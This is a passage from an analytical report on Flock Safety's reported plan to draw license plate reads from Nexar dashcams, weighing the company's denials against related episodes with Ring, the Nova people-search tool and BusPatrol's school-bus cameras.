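In the passage that FlowingData quotes, the August 2026 denial is a single sentence in which Cox paraphrases an email. "Executed" may not be Flock's own word, so its exact meaning is weak evidence.

The word "execute" is also ambiguous, because executing a contract can mean signing it or carrying it out. TechSpot took the first meaning and wrote that the companies "did not ink the deal", while Tom's Guide wrote that the deal "never materialized", which is closer to the second. If Flock meant that it never carried out the partnership, the companies could still have signed a contract. If it meant that nobody signed a partnership contract, they could still have had a smaller agreement, such as one covering Flock's trial access to Nexar's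 data.

On either reading, Flock was denying that Nexar regularly supplied it with plate reads. Flock has an interest in denying this, but there is some independent reason to believe it. TechSpot says Flock has cameras in about 6,000 communities. If hundreds of thousands of dashcams had been feeding the network, officers across the country would have seen sightings from moving cars in their search results, and somebody would probably have mentioned it by now. Residents such as Hunyar have also obtained many Flock records, and nobody has reported finding a dashcam read in them.

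A test is harder to rule out. Flock had access to Nexar's blurred images, and it could truthfully say it never executed the partnership even if its engineers had spent weeks studying them. The denial would also be consistent with a small trial using readable plates, but Nexar said Flock only had blurred data, and nobody has produced evidence of such a trial.

The denial also covers only the past and only Nexar. Flock could approach Nexar again, or buy license plate reads from another company with cameras in cars, without contradicting anything it has said.

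Flock hasn't said when or why the partnership failed. The Nexar breach of September 2025 is an obvious possible reason, because Flock was already facing questions about its own security. Nexar's promises to customers about police could also have been an obstacle, as could the cost of reading plates on hundreds of thousands of small cameras. These are guesses, and the talks may have just gradually stopped.

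### "Nearly", "close" and "abandoned"

Wieland's "nearly" or TechSpot's "close" would need evidence such as a signed contract, a launch date, a customer waiting to buy, or a working test on readable plates. None has come to light.

TechSpot also errs in the other direction by calling the plans "abandoned", since Flock has not described a decision to stop. The same article says that Flock "is exploring ways to make its cameras more mobile", so a reader could think that the project had ended and was also still under way.

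Cushing was more careful in Techdirt. He conceded that his own headline suggested a failed attempt, but wrote that "there's really nothing on the record" to show that the plan had been completely dropped. He compared it to a legal claim dismissed without prejudice, which can be filed again. That is a fair description of Flock's position, although Cushing also wrote that no company had given a statement, which contradicts his own report of Flock's denial.

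Cushing also assumed that bad press had caused a "pause". The first article, published a year before the August 2026 coverage, might have caused one, but the August coverage can't have, because Flock was already saying by then that the partnership had never happened.

### How Flock and Ring ended their integration

In October 2025, about two months after the Georgia pitch, Flock and Amazon-owned Ring announced another plan to connect police to cameras that private individuals had bought. Police using Flock's software could have posted requests for footage in Ring's Neighbors app during an investigation, and Ring's customers could have chosen each time whether to send a video, according to GeekWire. The Nexar pitch did not offer camera owners that choice.

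Ring and Flock both announced on 12 February 2026 that they had cancelled their planned Community Requests integration. Ring (2026) called it a joint decision and said the integration would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It also said the integration had never launched and no customer's video had gone to Flock. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) also said that no videos had been sent. It did not mention resources, and said the decision would let each company best serve its own customers.

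Few people accepted the official reason, because four days before the cancellation Ring had run a Super Bowl ad about using its cameras to find lost dogs. The Record's *Ring ends partnership plans with Flock days after privacy blowback* reports that viewers worried the same technology could track people. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive about it the day before the cancellation. A Flock spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that Flock hadn't known the ad was coming and had nothing to do with it, and that the partnership was cancelled because of limited resources.

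Flock may also have said that it canceled after talking to customers, public officials and community groups. This comes from a statement reposted in techyes.pages.dev's *Flock safety pausing partnership with ring* (2026), a weak source. The same item quotes Flock as "pausing further exploration" of a partnership. If the quotation is accurate, Flock left itself room to return to Ring even as it announced the cancellation.

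So the Ring announcements do not reliably explain why the companies stopped. They are much more useful on what happened to customers' data, because both companies said publicly that no videos had changed hands. Nexar has given its customers no equivalent statement about plate reads. Ring also kept its system for police requests, which it runs with Flock's competitor Axon, so police requests continued after the Flock partnership ended.

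### Hacked data in Nova

Flock's other announced reversal came before the Nexar pitch and concerned Nova, a tool that lets police connect plate reads with other records to get from a license plate to a person and that person's associates. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Flock had discussed supplying Nova with data from breaches, including a 2021 breach of the parking app ParkMobile. One employee wrote on the company's Slack that they were "pretty horrified" and asked what would happen if someone stole data from Flock.

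Flock told its staff on 30 May 2025 that it would not supply hacked data. According to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*, an executive said at an all-hands meeting that investigators had asked for the data and that Flock had explored the idea before a policy review rejected it. 404 Media attributed the change to its own reporting and to pressure from employees. The review, the reporting and the pressure may all have contributed, since Flock says its reviews take public opinion into account.

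In *Correcting the Record* (2025), published the same day, Flock Safety said the original report relied on "dubious sources", including rumors and early product discussions. But the executive had just confirmed that Flock had considered the idea. The dispute was about whether Flock had decided to use the data or was only considering it, much like the later uncertainty over Nexar.

With Nova, though, Flock promised that it "will not supply dark web data". Its statement on Nexar included no such commitment about the future. The Nova promise covers only data that Flock itself supplies. Flock also wrote that some police agencies were already using breached data they had found themselves, and it did not promise to stop them.

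Critics have questioned whether Flock kept the promise. In *License Plate Reader Company Flock Said It Does Not Use Dark Web*, van Pelt pointed to another writer's analysis of Nova's code, which found a data source named "Dark Data" that could be searched by Social Security number or credit card number. Van Pelt concluded that Flock uses such data extensively. The code shows that somebody built the feature into Nova's interface, but not that Flock supplied any data through it. The feature could be left over from the abandoned idea, or meant for data that agencies supply themselves.

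Flock wrote that every product goes through a policy review early in development and that it releases only products that pass. Three months later, it was pitching the Nexar partnership to a state office. Either the partnership had passed its review by then or Flock was promoting it before the review was finished. Flock has not said which, or whether a review is what stopped the partnership.

### BusPatrol's plan involved Axon

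A separate plan for school buses has added to the confusion. BusPatrol reportedly planned to share data with Axon, and no arrangement between BusPatrol and Flock has come to light. But The Next Web wrote that a "similar arrangement" with BusPatrol "has already been deployed", which might suggest that Flock had got mobile plate readers another way.

BusPatrol's cameras are meant to catch drivers who illegally pass a stopped school bus. In May 2026, 404 Media's *‘BusPatrol’ Put AI Cameras in Tens of Thousands of School Buses* reported that the company planned to have them read the plates of every vehicle the buses passed and to let police search the results. The article, which cites leaked documents and a source, also reported that BusPatrol had already taken steps to share the data with Axon. The Next Web was right that the cameras were in use, but its claim that the plate-reading arrangement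 was also in use has no support in the article, which describes it as a plan.

BusPatrol's *Privacy, Security, and School Bus Safety*, which was online in September 2026, gives a very different account. It says that the company's cameras record violations only while a bus is stopped with its stop arm out, that police see only the evidence for each suspected violation, and that the company shares no data with third parties. These statements are all in the present tense, so, like Flock's email of August 2025, they could be accurate even if there is a plan that hasn't started.

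The bus plan is smaller than the Nexar plan, with about 40,000 buses compared with 350,000 dashcams. But it is further along in that BusPatrol installed its cameras under contracts with public bodies and would not need the consent of hundreds of thousands of individual owners. Those contracts also give school districts and local governments a chance to refuse, which they would not have had with the Nexar plan.

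### Signs of a revival

By 6 December 2026, no contract, product or statement had emerged to show that Flock and Nexar had resumed their talks. In an interview for Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails*, given in the week after the presentation came out, Langley said he wanted to counter the "misconception that we are some evil entity that has these diabolical plans". In that remark he defended Flock's motives but made no commitment about dashcams.

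Flock's products also suggest that it did not go ahead with the plan. Its closest product to a mobile reader is a trailer that police can move to a large event or a high-crime area, announced in Flock Safety's *Deploy Smarter, Respond Faster* (2025). In December 2026 the product menu on Flock's website listed plate readers, video cameras, trailers, audio detectors and drones, but no dashcam. This is only modest evidence, because Nexar would have supplied data and might never have appeared as a product. The menu has a separate entry for partners and integrations.

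In a 2026 blog post, Nexar told customers that police need a subpoena. This is the best sign from the company that the plan is dormant, because Nexar would have to withdraw or ignore that statement to sell searchable plate reads.

Flock could also get plate reads from other companies. Carscoops' *Flock Cameras Are Under Fire* (2026) describes MVTRAC, a company that serves car lenders and says it collects more than 500 million plate reads a month through over 600 repossession businesses. That figure is within the range estimated earlier for the Nexar dashcams. DRN has an even larger archive, but the company belongs to Motorola Solutions, which competes with Flock. There is no evidence that Flock gets reads from either MVTRAC or DRN.

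Flock's finances could push it to revive the plan or to drop it. The company cut nearly 400 jobs in December 2026 after growing more slowly than it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). In *An Important Update on Our Team*, Flock said it would refocus on drones, "responsible LPR" (license plate readers) and community safety. With fewer staff and a recent promise of more responsible plate reading, Flock would take a considerable risk by reviving a plan that critics called the conscription of drivers.

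The plan still has commercial appeal. TechSpot noted that Axon and Motorola both sell plate readers for moving vehicles, and Fortune counted at least 30 cities that canceled their Flock contracts between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Canceling lets a city have the cameras on its poles switched off, but it would not give the city that power over dashcams in Lyft cars.
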